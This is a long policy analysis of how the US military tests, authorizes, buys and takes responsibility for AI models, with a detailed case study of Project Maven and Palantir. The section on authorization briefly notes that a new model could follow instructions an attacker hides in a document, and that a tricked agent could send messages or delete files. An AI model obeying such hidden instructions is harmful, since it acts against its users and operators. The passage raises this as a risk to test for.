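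Testing could be quicker, and some of the delay comes from duplicated work. Courtney gives the example of an Air Force AI system that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, its testers would start again and wouldn't even have to read the Air Force's results. But some of the work is unavoidable. Pentagon policy requires testers to use data independent of the contractor's training data, because a model can do well on examples it was trained on and fail on new ones. Congress also wants more testing. In the defense act for fiscal year 2026, it told the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to write department-wide standards and testing procedures for AI models.

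How fast to update a model should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether a person will catch it. For drafting memos or summarizing regulations, the newest model is nearly always the better choice, since the reader can correct an error in a minute. When a model helps select targets, its operators need to know how it fails, which they learn by working with one version for a while. They would do better to keep the tested version in service while others try out its replacement, unless the old one has a security flaw that must be fixed immediately.

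The Pentagon partly accepts this distinction. Officials there and at OpenAI do not intend the models on GenAI.mil for combat, according to Military Times, and the department is developing its combat systems separately. But Hegseth asked for rapid updates "across all echelons", so the 30-day rule sets the same deadline for models used to fill in travel forms as for models used to plan battles.

### France's longer commitment

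France plans military spending further ahead. Its parliament passes a programming law covering several years, currently 2024 to 2030, but still votes the money each year. The armed forces ministry's contract with Mistral AI also covers several years, running for three.

The Pentagon wants several competing suppliers and the newest model from each, while France has built this agreement around one national company. Because Mistral adapts its models for the ministry, the ministry has more influence over the product's development than a subscriber to a standard chatbot would, and Mistral has time to learn what the armed forces need. The drawback is the dependence that Michael called a mistake. If Mistral falls behind its American and Chinese rivals before the contract ends in late 2028, the ministry will have to accept a weaker model or find another supplier, and choosing a foreign one would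 mean losing some of the control that it chose Mistral to protect.

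## The stages and criteria of transfer

A new system in the American military normally passes through seven stages: prototype, test and evaluation, authorization to operate, acceptance, production contract, program of record and sustainment. Different officials decide at each stage and apply different criteria, so a chatbot that users like and that has passed its security review can still be shut down if it is left out of the next year's budget.

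| Stage | Who decides | Main criterion | What passes to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | A contracting official, with senior approval above $100 million | The project meets one of four legal conditions | Part of the cost |
| Test and evaluation | The program office, on its testers' advice | The system does its job in realistic conditions | Nothing yet |
| Authorization to operate | The official responsible for the network | The security risk is tolerable | The security risk on that network |
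| Acceptance | A contracting official or a delegate | The delivery matches the contract | The duty to pay, and ownership of anything bought outright |
| Production contract | A contracting official, with senior approval for large follow-on awards | The prototype succeeded | The cost of continued use, plus whatever else the parties agree |
| Program of record | The military service, the defense secretary's staff and Congress | A validated need and a place in the budget | The long-term cost, with a named office accountable for the system |
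| Sustainment | The program office | The system still works and is worth its cost | Upkeep, so far as the government has the rights and staff for it |

In practice, the stages don't follow a strict order. Security reviewers often start work during the prototype stage, and troops may depend on a system long before it becomes a program of record. The government doesn't automatically receive the model's weights at any stage.

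### Prototype agreements

The Pentagon often tries out commercial technology under an other transaction agreement, a form of contract exempt from most procurement rules. Officials and the company negotiate nearly all the terms, including rights in the software. The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through these agreements in fiscal year 2016 and more than $18 billion in 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them the default for programs on the software acquisition pathway. But officials may see less of a contractor's costs than they would under a standard contract.

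A prototype can legally be a finished product. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, the term includes "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". A chatbot that millions of civilians already use can therefore count as a prototype when the Pentagon tries it on military work.

An official may sign a prototype agreement only if the project meets one of four conditions:

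- A nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part.
- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive finds that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

An AI developer will usually already meet the first condition. "Nontraditional" broadly means that a company has not recently done defense work under the full federal cost accounting rules. GAO puts even Microsoft in this category, although the company received $1.7 billion through other transaction agreements in four years.

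Larger agreements need more senior approval. If the Pentagon expects to spend more than $100 million, counting all options to extend the work, the head of the contracting organization must state in writing that this type of agreement is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, the senior procurement executive normally decides, and must find that critical national security objectives depend on the agreement. The department must also give Congress 30 days' notice.

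In June 2025 the Pentagon's AI office made such an award to OpenAI, and in July it added Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million. The total would reach $800 million only if the office used all its options, which Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) cautioned was not guaranteed. The office wanted the companies to develop AI agents for various military tasks. Anthropic describes its award as a two-year prototype agreement, which would have run until about July 2027. According to the trade report *Four AI Giants Join Pentagon’s Push for Agentic Systems*, the Pentagon had disclosed no specific orders under the awards.

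These agreements transferred little responsibility. The Pentagon paid some of the cost and chose what to try, while the companies kept ownership of models they had built with private money.

### Test and evaluation

In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specification. In operational testing, typical users try to do their jobs with it in realistic conditions. The Pentagon measures technical progress on a nine-level scale, described in *The Transition Maturity Framework (TMaF) Quick Start Guide* (2026) from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. At level 7 a prototype works in an operational environment, at level 8 the finished system has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has worked on real missions.

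The scale suits a system whose design eventually stops changing. When a developer replaces a frontier model that has reached level 9, the new version is arguably only at level 7 or 8, since nobody has yet used it on a mission.

The American military has no single examination that every AI model must pass. The nearest thing to a general standard is in the presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Under it, agencies must make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Suppose an agency wants a model to summarize intelligence reports. Testers might examine the four properties like this:

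- **Reliability** is the ability to perform as required under given conditions. Testers would count the errors in summaries of ordinary reports.
- **Robustness** is the ability to keep performing in varied conditions, including ones the designers did not intend. Testers would add garbled or doctored reports.
- **Steerability** is the ability to shape the system's internal behavior toward given objectives. Testers could change the instructions and see whether the summaries changed to match.
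- **Controllability** is the ability to monitor the system and correct it. Testers would check whether an operator could notice a run of bad summaries and stop it.

The memorandum gave the defense secretary (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. These had to include methods for sustaining high-security systems after they enter service. The memorandum itself contains no passing scores. The same officials and several other departments also had to write a joint strategy setting baseline security practices. A plan for computing facilities, due after 90 days, had to include a test range for AI.

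The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026, and neither the test methods nor the security strategy seems to be public. White House officials review both before publication, and the test methods may be classified, so outsiders may never see all of them. Without common methods, each program office presumably sets its own thresholds, so a pass in one office is hard to compare with a pass in another.

The White House also gave agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures so that they can get new models from several vendors quickly. Agencies can follow both orders only if the standard tests are short enough to repeat for every release.

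Testing does not by itself transfer responsibility, but it affects later arguments about blame. If testers report a flaw and the program office fields the model anyway, the government can hardly say the developer hid the flaw.

### Authorization to operate

A well-tested model still needs an authorization to operate from the official responsible for the network. The program office first describes the system, the data it will handle and the damage a breach could do. It then chooses and implements security controls, such as encryption, access rules and activity logs. Assessors check the controls and list the remaining weaknesses. The official reads their findings and can authorize the system, with or without conditions, or refuse. An ordinary authorization lasts up to three years, though a major change to the system can require a new one.

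The official judges the danger to the network and its data, which depends little on the quality of the model's answers. A chatbot that gives confident but wrong advice about ship maintenance could therefore pass.

GPT-4 took 18 months to reach Microsoft's top-secret cloud, which probably included a good deal of engineering as well as approval. But approval alone could take that long if three services approved a system one after another, since Courtney estimates three to six months or longer for each.

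Reciprocity, in which a second office relies on the first office's security assessment instead of repeating it, should prevent that kind of delay. The second office's official still has to accept the risk and may refuse, as the Army's official did with NIPRGPT.

### How far an approved model falls behind

Suppose approval takes A days and the developer releases a new version every R days. If the office submits each version on its release day, and reviewers can work on several at once, the model in use will on average be A/R releases behind the newest one. OpenAI's five major releases between February and December 2025 came about 70 days apart. At that pace, if approval took 180 days, the military's model would on average be 180/70, or about 2.6, releases behind.

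An office with few reviewers would do worse, assuming it finishes one version before starting on the newest available. If approval time (A) is longer than the gap between releases (R), the approved model is about A/R releases behind on its first day and 2A/R behind just before its replacement arrives, for an average of 1.5 times A/R.

| Approval time | Releases behind, several reviews at once | Releases behind, one review at a time |
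|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 90 days | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 180 days | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 540 days | 7.7 | 11.6 |

The two figures in the top row are equal because a 30-day review always ends before the next release.

New model versions reach users sooner if the authorization covers the platform instead of each version. Reviewers approve the login system, storage, filters and network connections once and treat the model as a replaceable part, so a new version needs only a short check. If the check takes ten days and a new version comes out every 70 days, the model in use is on average about 0.14 releases behind, and users have the newest version roughly six days out of seven.

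A new model can introduce security problems even when everything around it stays the same. For instance, it might follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, where the old version ignored them. The short check therefore has to include attacks on the model itself. This matters most for agents that can send messages or delete files, because a tricked agent can do damage before anyone reads its output.

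### Acceptance

When the Army buys a truck, an inspector compares it with the specification and an authorized official signs to accept it. The Army then owns the truck and must pay for it. If the brakes fail a year later, the manufacturer has to honor any warranty. But under standard contract terms, the Army can't take back its acceptance unless it discovers a hidden defect, fraud or a gross mistake amounting to fraud.

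The copy of o3 at Los Alamos could go through a similar process. Laboratory staff could run an agreed set of problems, check the score against the contract and sign to accept the model. The laboratory would not own the weights, but they would be the same a year later, so the signed acceptance would still apply to the model in use.

Acceptance fits a cloud service poorly because the service keeps changing. An agency might test and accept a model on Monday, and the developer might replace it on Thursday. Officials can instead accept the service each month when they approve the invoice. At that point they know that people could log in and how many did, but probably not whether the answers got worse during the month.

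Hidden defects are also hard to define for AI, because every large model has weaknesses that nobody knows about at delivery. A buyer who finds one has a strong claim only if the contract set a standard that the model fails to meet, such as an error rate of no more than 2 percent on a secret set of supply messages. Ordinary terms of service contain no such standard. Other transaction agreements don't automatically include the standard acceptance clauses, so negotiators have to write their own.

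The two sides could agree on a test procedure that applies to every version. The contract would specify the test problems and the minimum score, and the government could stay on the old version for some weeks if the new one failed. The June 2026 memorandum makes such a clause more likely, because agencies must now prevent vendors from materially modifying, without government approval, a system that troops depend on. Negotiators will have to decide what "materially" covers, since a small change to a filter can affect a user's work more than a new model does.

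### Production contracts and the 2025 awards

After a prototype, the Pentagon can give the same company a production contract without a new competition if it used competitive procedures to choose the participants and they completed the prototype successfully. For software, production mostly means continued or wider use. If the award will exceed $100 million, a senior official must also find in writing that it is essential to critical national security objectives, and notify Congress. These rules were still in force in September 2026. The defense act of December 2025 only corrected the spelling of a job title in them, judging by the amendment notes in PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*.

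The Pentagon decides whether a prototype has succeeded, and the law sets no minimum score or number of users. This saves time when a prototype has clearly worked. But rivals can't compete again, even if one has overtaken the winner, which can easily happen in AI over a two-year agreement.

The December 2025 act widened a separate route, the commercial solutions opening, in which the Pentagon invites companies to propose commercial products for a general need. Officials can now award follow-on production without competition for any commercial product or service, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, a law firm's summary. Previously it had to be "innovative". Officials still have to justify the decision. The first award can be an other transaction agreement, according to Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026), so the company can negotiate intellectual property and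 data rights.

Many programs change the type of contract at this point. Officials planned to move 10 of the 18 weapon systems that GAO examined to standard contracts for production, partly because they wanted to see the contractor's costs and avoid overpaying. The sample covered missile defense, long-range weapons and space systems, so it may not be a good guide to AI. Officials have less reason to switch if the developer publishes its prices.

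A production award also doesn't prove that a product is ready. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for an augmented-reality headset, but the headset had hardware and software faults. The Army cut the program back and planned a new competition.

It is unclear whether any of the four AI companies has received a production award that formally followed from its 2025 prototype. Anthropic's agreement seems to have ended early. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported that President Trump ordered the government to stop using the company's products on February 27, 2026, and that OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks hours later. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's $200 million contract as already cancelled.

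A week later, however, *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) still described the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's technology to analyze imagery and other intelligence as part of the $200 million pilot. It also reported that American forces were using the technology in the war against Iran. Both accounts could be right if the Pentagon had formally ended the contract before it could stop using the software. Months later, the Pentagon was still planning to move its classified work off Anthropic by October.

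If the cancellation stood, Anthropic could probably no longer get a production contract without competing for it, because it had not completed the prototype. But it was ahead by the ordinary measure of military usefulness. By early March its models had reached classified systems through a partnership with Palantir, while the other three companies' models were not yet in use on them.

On May 1, before the remaining prototypes were finished, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok were all on GenAI.mil by the end of August. Frontier models reached more than a million military users within about a year of the prototype awards, with no announced production stage in between.

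### Program of record and sustainment

A program of record has its own line in the defense budget, a multi-year plan and an office accountable for it. A program gets this status only if a military service puts it in its five-year plan, the defense secretary's staff keep it there, and Congress votes the money. The need behind the program must be both formally approved and funded, which don't always happen at the same time. On MITRE's scale for requirements, a formally approved need without funding is level 8 and a funded one is level 9.

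Program-of-record status matters because a laboratory can end an experiment when its money runs out, whereas a program manager has to explain delays and overruns to Congress. Troops can also plan their training around such a program with more confidence, although Congress votes on its funding each year and may cut it.

For AI, the program is more likely to be the system around the model than the model itself. For example, the Army could set up a program for intelligence analysis and use whichever model works best in it. The Army would then be responsible for the surrounding system over many years, while each developer would remain responsible for changing its own model.

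Sustainment begins once people depend on the system. The program office then decides when to repair, update or retire it. In conventional acquisition this stage follows a finished design, but the software pathway rests on the idea that "software is never done", which *Transition Maturity Framework (TMaF)* (Zides, Youngbull and colleagues, 2024) gives as the reason software needs separate treatment. A frontier model is likewise never finished, so the government cannot take over a completed system and simply maintain it. A government that only subscribes to the model takes on little at this stage beyond paying for it.

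### Why prototypes stall

The Pentagon does not know how many of its prototypes reach production. GAO found that in fiscal year 2024 the Pentagon committed more than $16 billion to prototype agreements and about $2 billion to production agreements. These amounts can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the $2 billion went largely to products that began as prototypes in earlier years, and many successful projects move to standard contracts, which the Pentagon doesn't systematically trace back to the prototypes. The Pentagon has agreed to start tracking those contracts, but until it does, nobody can tell whether the growth in prototype spending has put more equipment in the field.

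Defense officials call the gap between a working prototype and a funded program the "valley of death". MITRE instead describes several "ditches", because a project can fail in more than one way. The manufacturer may be unable to produce enough, or no program office may have committed to the project. The technology may not match any funded requirement, or the troops may not be trained to use it or may not want it. MITRE considers these barriers typically organizational, not technical.

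The Pentagon's Operational Energy-Innovation Directorate, which funds new energy technology for the military, had noticed the same pattern by the end of 2022. A project could score well on technology and manufacturing and still match no funded requirement, according to an article in the September-October 2025 issue of the Defense Acquisition University's *Defense Acquisition Magazine*. The technologists who led most projects also didn't know which program offices to approach or what to discuss with them.

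NIPRGPT had a similar weakness. It had an authorization and many users, but nobody could tell the Army who would pay for it after the research phase.

### The Transition Maturity Framework

MITRE and the energy directorate created the Transition Maturity Framework to find such gaps early. Its five scales, each running from 1 to 9, measure whether the technology works, whether industry can produce it, whether a program office has committed to it, whether it meets a funded requirement, and whether troops are willing and able to use it. MITRE lists activities for each level, so a team can see what to do next.

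Zides and colleagues describe an imaginary team trying to keep a drone in the air longer. The team has reached level 5 on technology and level 3 on manufacturing, but it has not spoken to any users or program offices and is at level 1 on both commitment and requirements. Its leader decides to stop improving the drone for a while and spend the money on raising those two scores to at least 4.

The energy directorate uses the scales to decide which projects to fund. To enter its prototyping fund, a project needs at least level 6 on technology and level 5 on both commitment and requirements. By the end it should reach level 7 on technology and level 8 on the other two. A project that enters at the minimum levels therefore needs to rise only one level on technology but three on each of the others.

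The framework is a sensible response to the failures the directorate saw, but there is no evidence yet that it works. The directorate first applied it fully to proposals for fiscal year 2025, and the first projects were still under way when *An Actionable Framework & Interactive Web Application for Transitioning Technology* (Zides and Faucher, 2026) described their data. The framework also fits AI imperfectly. In 2024 MITRE told software teams to ignore the manufacturing scale, and in June 2026 it still listed a software scale as "coming soon". For a frontier model, a useful substitute for the manufacturing scale might be a measure of whether the right network has enough computing power to serve everyone who needs the model.

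### What a transition agreement contains

A project reaches level 8 on the commitment scale when the program manager and the technology's developer sign a transition agreement and the program office commits money. MITRE's guide has no template for this agreement, but the earlier levels indicate what the two sides need to settle. By level 6 they have agreed on technical goals and an estimated schedule. By level 7 they have a strategy for integrating the technology, an estimate of the cost and a list of possible funding sources. The agreement can also include contingencies, which the parties deal with as the program takes over.

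Suppose the Army wants a model that sorts supply requests. The developer might promise 98 percent accuracy on the Army's test messages by June 2027, and the program office might promise to obtain an authorization to operate by September. The office would pay $12 million a year starting in October 2028 if the model had met the accuracy goal.

For AI, the two sides should also settle some matters that are not on MITRE's list: which later versions the agreement covers, who repeats the tests after an update, where the model will run, whether the government may keep a copy if the company withdraws, and who must fix a fault that soldiers find in the field. Even then, funding remains uncertain because a program manager can't promise money that Congress has not yet approved.

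## Project Maven from 2017 to 2026

Project Maven has the longest documented transfer of any military AI system. The Pentagon started it in 2017, and responsibility for it has since moved among several offices. It has gone through most of the seven stages, though in an unusual order. American forces were using it to find targets in a war with Iran before it had a settled place in the defense budget.

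The name "Maven" can refer to the whole program or to a software platform within it. The program includes models that recognize vehicles and buildings in drone video. Palantir built the platform, called the Maven Smart System, which shows users the models' detections alongside other intelligence. The transfer that the Pentagon ordered in 2026 concerns the platform.

### Google's exit and Palantir's role

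Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, launched Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Drones in Iraq and Afghanistan had filmed more than analysts could watch, and some of the video went unwatched. Software that marked people and vehicles would let analysts start with the parts that mattered.

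Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against working on military AI. Palantir, a data-analysis company, stepped in soon afterwards and has been the main industry partner since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. ExecutiveBiz's *ECS’ John Heneghan on Supporting NGA’s Maven Program* reports that ECS, a technology firm, has also been a lead contractor since 2017. By its own count, ECS has delivered 1,500 models, some commercial and some "government-off-the-shelf", which usually means the government owns them.

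Palantir's platform combines its data on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Possible targets appear in yellow boxes. A user can pick one, compare the aircraft and weapons available nearby, order a strike and watch the result without switching programs. Palantir later added large language models, beginning with Anthropic's Claude, so that users could ask about the data in ordinary language. In 2026 the Pentagon decided to replace Claude.

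The best public measure of the platform's capability comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. Using the platform, about 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps matched the performance of a celebrated Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. An exercise is easier than a war, but that can hardly explain a hundredfold difference in staff.

### The split between two agencies

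Maven began under the undersecretary of defense for intelligence. In 2022 the Biden administration divided most of it between two organizations. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, produced the image-recognition models that picked out possible targets. The Pentagon's AI office paid for licenses for the Palantir software that displayed those targets, and managed the functions that work with text.

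The transfer to the AI office soon stalled. Fiscal year 2023 began in October 2022 without a full budget, and Congress passed a stopgap that kept spending level until mid-December. *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reports that Margaret Palmieri, the AI office's deputy head, said the stopgap was the one thing preventing the whole transition. Stopgap budgets do tend to block new spending of this kind, though blaming Congress was also convenient for her office.

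The geospatial agency took over the imagery work in 2023. Palantir said in a 2024 press release that Maven had become a program of record there. But in 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would make the Maven Smart System a program of record, as if for the first time.

The two announcements seem to describe different things. In 2023 the label applied to the geospatial agency's program, while the AI office kept paying for the platform separately. In 2026 it meant the platform itself would have its own line in the defense budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year plan, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*. When DefenseScoop asked the geospatial agency how the two transitions differed, the agency referred the question to the Pentagon, which declined to answer on security grounds.

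The earlier funding is hard for outsiders to trace. Some of Project Maven's money was in a research budget line belonging to the AI office, and its detailed plans are classified, according to HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)*, a summary of budget documents.

### Contract ceilings and money spent

Palantir's platform moved from prototype to production in May 2024, almost two years before the Pentagon ordered program-of-record status for it. The Army awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The contract expanded access from a limited number of operators trying out the system to thousands of users at the Joint Staff and five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a particular function. In May 2025 the Pentagon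 raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 because it expected more demand.

Both figures are ceilings, the most the government can order in total, rather than amounts Palantir has received. The government places orders as it needs them under this type of contract. The first order was for $153 million, according to Defense Daily, or just under a third of the original ceiling. The Pentagon has not published a running total.

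The Pentagon's budget documents give a better idea of the scale of spending than the contract's ceiling does. In fiscal year 2025, when the ceiling rose by about $800 million, the Pentagon planned to spend just over $103 million on the whole budget line that pays for Maven licenses. Palantir's income from Maven could be lower than that, because the line also pays for cloud computing and other companies' work, or higher, because some military services may buy licenses with their own money.

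### The memorandum of March 9, 2026

Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record in a memorandum on March 9, 2026, during the war with Iran. Every combatant command already used the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Feinberg argued that the new status would bring stable funding, rigorous testing standards and clear accountability. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* reported that he gave officials almost two dozen instructions to complete by September 30, the end of the fiscal year.

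A Maven program office inside the AI office was to take over administration, oversight and user support from the geospatial agency. Feinberg allowed 30 days to transfer oversight, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carried a Reuters report.

The job of authorizing official was to pass from the geospatial agency to the Pentagon's research and engineering directorate, and would also cover the commercial cloud on which the platform runs. The AI office belongs to that directorate, so the organization responsible for spreading Maven would also decide whether its risks were tolerable. The geospatial agency had also both administered and authorized the system, but it was not the office paying for more licenses. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that a rushed transition probably left security flaws, but did not identify any.

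All the Maven contracts were to move to the Army's existing enterprise agreement, apparently the one it reached with Palantir in the summer of 2025, which combined 75 contracts and is worth up to $10 billion. The Army would therefore place the orders for a program that the AI office runs. An AI office manager who wanted to withhold payment for poor work would presumably have to persuade the Army's contracting staff first.

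Feinberg also allowed for delay by directing the research and engineering directorate to adjust the timetable on his behalf if it found that a task would interfere with getting Maven to its users. This was a sensible precaution in wartime, but it made the September deadline easier to miss. Northern Command said it expected no disruption, and Transportation Command had no concerns. Central Command, which had the most to lose from an interruption, referred questions to the Pentagon.

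Maven might stay in the AI office only temporarily. Feinberg asked Emil Michael, who heads the research and engineering directorate, to consider a new office for joint command and control, the effort to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of all the services. Maven could then move there permanently.

### Whether Maven met the deadline

The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that it met the September 30 deadline. Eight weeks before the deadline, an official would say only that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). By then the AI office had a new director for the program, Army Colonel Molly Solsbury, so at least part of the reorganization had happened.

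The money for the platform is in a budget line called Mission Command Applications, which DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) describes.

| Fiscal year | Mission Command Applications | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | More than $103 million | Planned spending |
| 2026 | More than $240 million | Planned spending |
| 2027 | More than $2 billion | Requested from Congress |
| 2028 to 2031 | More than $1.9 billion a year | Planned requests |

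Budget officials attributed the eightfold jump in 2027 to the change from a "rapidly deployed product" to a program of record. More than $1.5 billion of that year's request is for wider access to Maven, and that amount alone exceeds the ceiling of the 2024 contract as amended. The program could not have grown at this rate without a larger contract, which may be one reason for moving it to the Army's agreement. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure, $2.3 billion, but that includes the Joint Fires Network, another battle management system.

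The Pentagon has given the platform a funding line and a five-year plan, but Congress had not approved its fiscal year 2027 funding by November 15, more than six weeks into that year. The Senate's funding bill, the Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a committee draft. If a stopgap keeps the funding line at its 2026 level, the program will run on about an eighth of the money requested for it.

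Offices could exchange duties by the September 30 deadline, and may well have done so, but the larger budget belonged to a fiscal year that began the next day. Maven has run into the obstacle Palmieri complained of in 2022. A stopgap budget probably won't keep Maven from spreading, though. The military spent all of fiscal year 2025 under one, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, and the number of Maven users kept rising.

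### What the new status does for users

Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the new status is valuable mainly as a signal. The military services don't start most of the work to support a system, such as training people and maintaining equipment, until they see it is a program of record. Probasco told DefenseScoop that this was why Maven had no formal training and not enough computing power.

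The Marine Corps, however, had already given dozens of units access and training in August 2025, seven months before Feinberg's memorandum. It had tested the platform in exercises before that, according to its *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps*. The Army has worked Maven into courses at its Command and General Staff College, according to the service's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*. The services were evidently willing to train people on a system they found useful, whatever its status.

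The change since the memorandum has mostly been in scale. The Marine Corps' 2025 license covered only certain commands on one secret network. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that a new license took effect on October 1, 2026, and covers the whole service, including reserves, on any suitable network. The Corps is also encouraging each command to appoint someone to lead Maven's introduction and plans to publish further guidance. Probasco expected this sort of organized support, although demand was growing anyway, with about 5,500 Marines using the platform in the month before an August training summit.

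Probasco also thinks Maven succeeded because it had very little structure, and that it would not have grown so fast if it had become a program of record earlier. She worries that the new rules could now stifle the innovation that made it popular. Nobody can test what would have happened, but the timing fits her argument. The platform had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir says the number has doubled every six months for more than two years. From these figures, CSIS estimates about 80,000 users by May 2026. Nearly all of that growth came while Maven was still what budget officials called a rapidly deployed product.

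But the lack of structure also meant that some safeguards came late. Budget officials wrote that the 2027 money would "establish rigorous testing and evaluation standards". By then the military had used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours, according to defense officials whom Terrill cites. Maven had undergone some testing before the war, since ECS says it has validated 2,000 models for the program. But a platform that uses good models can still combine their findings badly or lead tired users to approve them too quickly, so common standards for the whole system would have been more useful before the war.

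### Dependence on Palantir

The former official who worried about security also told DefenseScoop that the outcome to watch for was Palantir making Maven the military's single command-and-control platform. "That would lock them in for a decade," the official said. Maven is now one of several systems for planning and fighting, and commanders could go back to others with some difficulty. If every other system came to depend on Maven, replacing it would mean rebuilding all the connections and retraining everyone at once.

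Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a September 2026 speech that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data, Edwards reported. Maven is also spreading beyond intelligence into logistics, supply and budgeting, and Defense One headlined its report of the speech "Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app". If the Pentagon falls out with Palantir, it can't go back to the systems it has retired.

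The Pentagon has some protection against dependence on Palantir because it pays other companies to build applications on Maven. Palantir said in 2024 that it would add any new sensor or AI tool that the government bought. This makes it easier to replace the parts that run on Maven, including the language models, but not much easier to replace Maven itself. A rival that builds a better tool for tracking ammunition has to connect it to Palantir's software, which may make users more dependent on the platform.

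The way the Pentagon pays adds to the dependence. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* notes that Congress pushed back against a subscription model for missile defense but not for surveillance and targeting software. The fear in both cases is that a contractor could raise the price of a critical system or restrict it. Palantir has not threatened to do either, and its large government business would give it strong reasons not to.

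### A program without a public director

Clear accountability was one of the promised benefits of the new status, yet by November 2026 the Pentagon would not say who ran the program. A source told Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, that Colonel Solsbury was no longer the program director and that several other senior posts in the office were vacant. Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm Solsbury's departure or name a successor.

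The silence coincided with a change in the office's name. In September President Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in their official writing and job titles, and the Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office. The order did not change existing AI regulations, and Stanley said the office's programs would continue without interruption. But the office redesigned its website, which now names only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes.

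Congress is considering a request for more than $1.5 billion for Maven, and its members need a named person who can explain how the money is spent. Savan Kong, who was the Pentagon's first chief experience officer, told Vincent that who runs Maven "isn't a minor detail." The Pentagon may have filled the director's post and kept the name private, and commanders who use Maven may know whom to call.

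### What moved and what stayed with Palantir

Published descriptions of Maven differ on who owns it. Terrill calls it government-owned software that Palantir developed, while Tech Policy Press reports that Palantir owns it and licenses it to the Army. Stanley called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product" when he demonstrated it in March 2026. Stanley's description is the most convincing because the Pentagon keeps buying licenses, which it wouldn't need to do if it owned the software. Terrill may have meant the wider Maven program, which does belong to the government.

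The table applies the parts of responsibility to the platform, leaving out liability for harm, which Feinberg's memorandum is not known to have changed.

| Part of responsibility | Before the memorandum | Under the memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the platform | Palantir | Palantir |
| Hosting it | Commercial cloud, with the geospatial agency as administrator | Commercial cloud, with the AI office as administrator |
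| Changing it | Palantir, with applications from other vendors | Palantir, with applications from other vendors |
| Authorizing operation | Geospatial agency | Research and engineering directorate |
| Deciding uses | Military commands | Military commands |
| Paying | AI office for most licenses | AI office for most licenses, through the Army's agreement |

Feinberg's memorandum made transfers only between government offices. Palantir gave up nothing and stands to gain a larger and steadier income. The memorandum therefore consolidated the government's purchasing without increasing its ownership. This may still be worthwhile, since one program office with a single budget can bargain harder than several offices buying separately.

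The geospatial agency presumably still produces the image-recognition models. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on Project Maven, read the memorandum as leaving that work unchanged but said she intended to check. If she is right, a single strike could rely on one agency's models, another office's administration and Palantir's software. Anyone investigating a mistaken strike would have to find out which had failed.

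Maven also fails the test of whether the government can keep, run and alter its copy without permission. Palantir's contracts may give the government more rights than an ordinary subscription would, but the budget request includes no plan to buy the platform outright. If the licenses lapsed, the government would keep its data, whatever imagery models it owns and tens of thousands of trained users, but it would need another platform.

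## What maintenance involves and who pays for it

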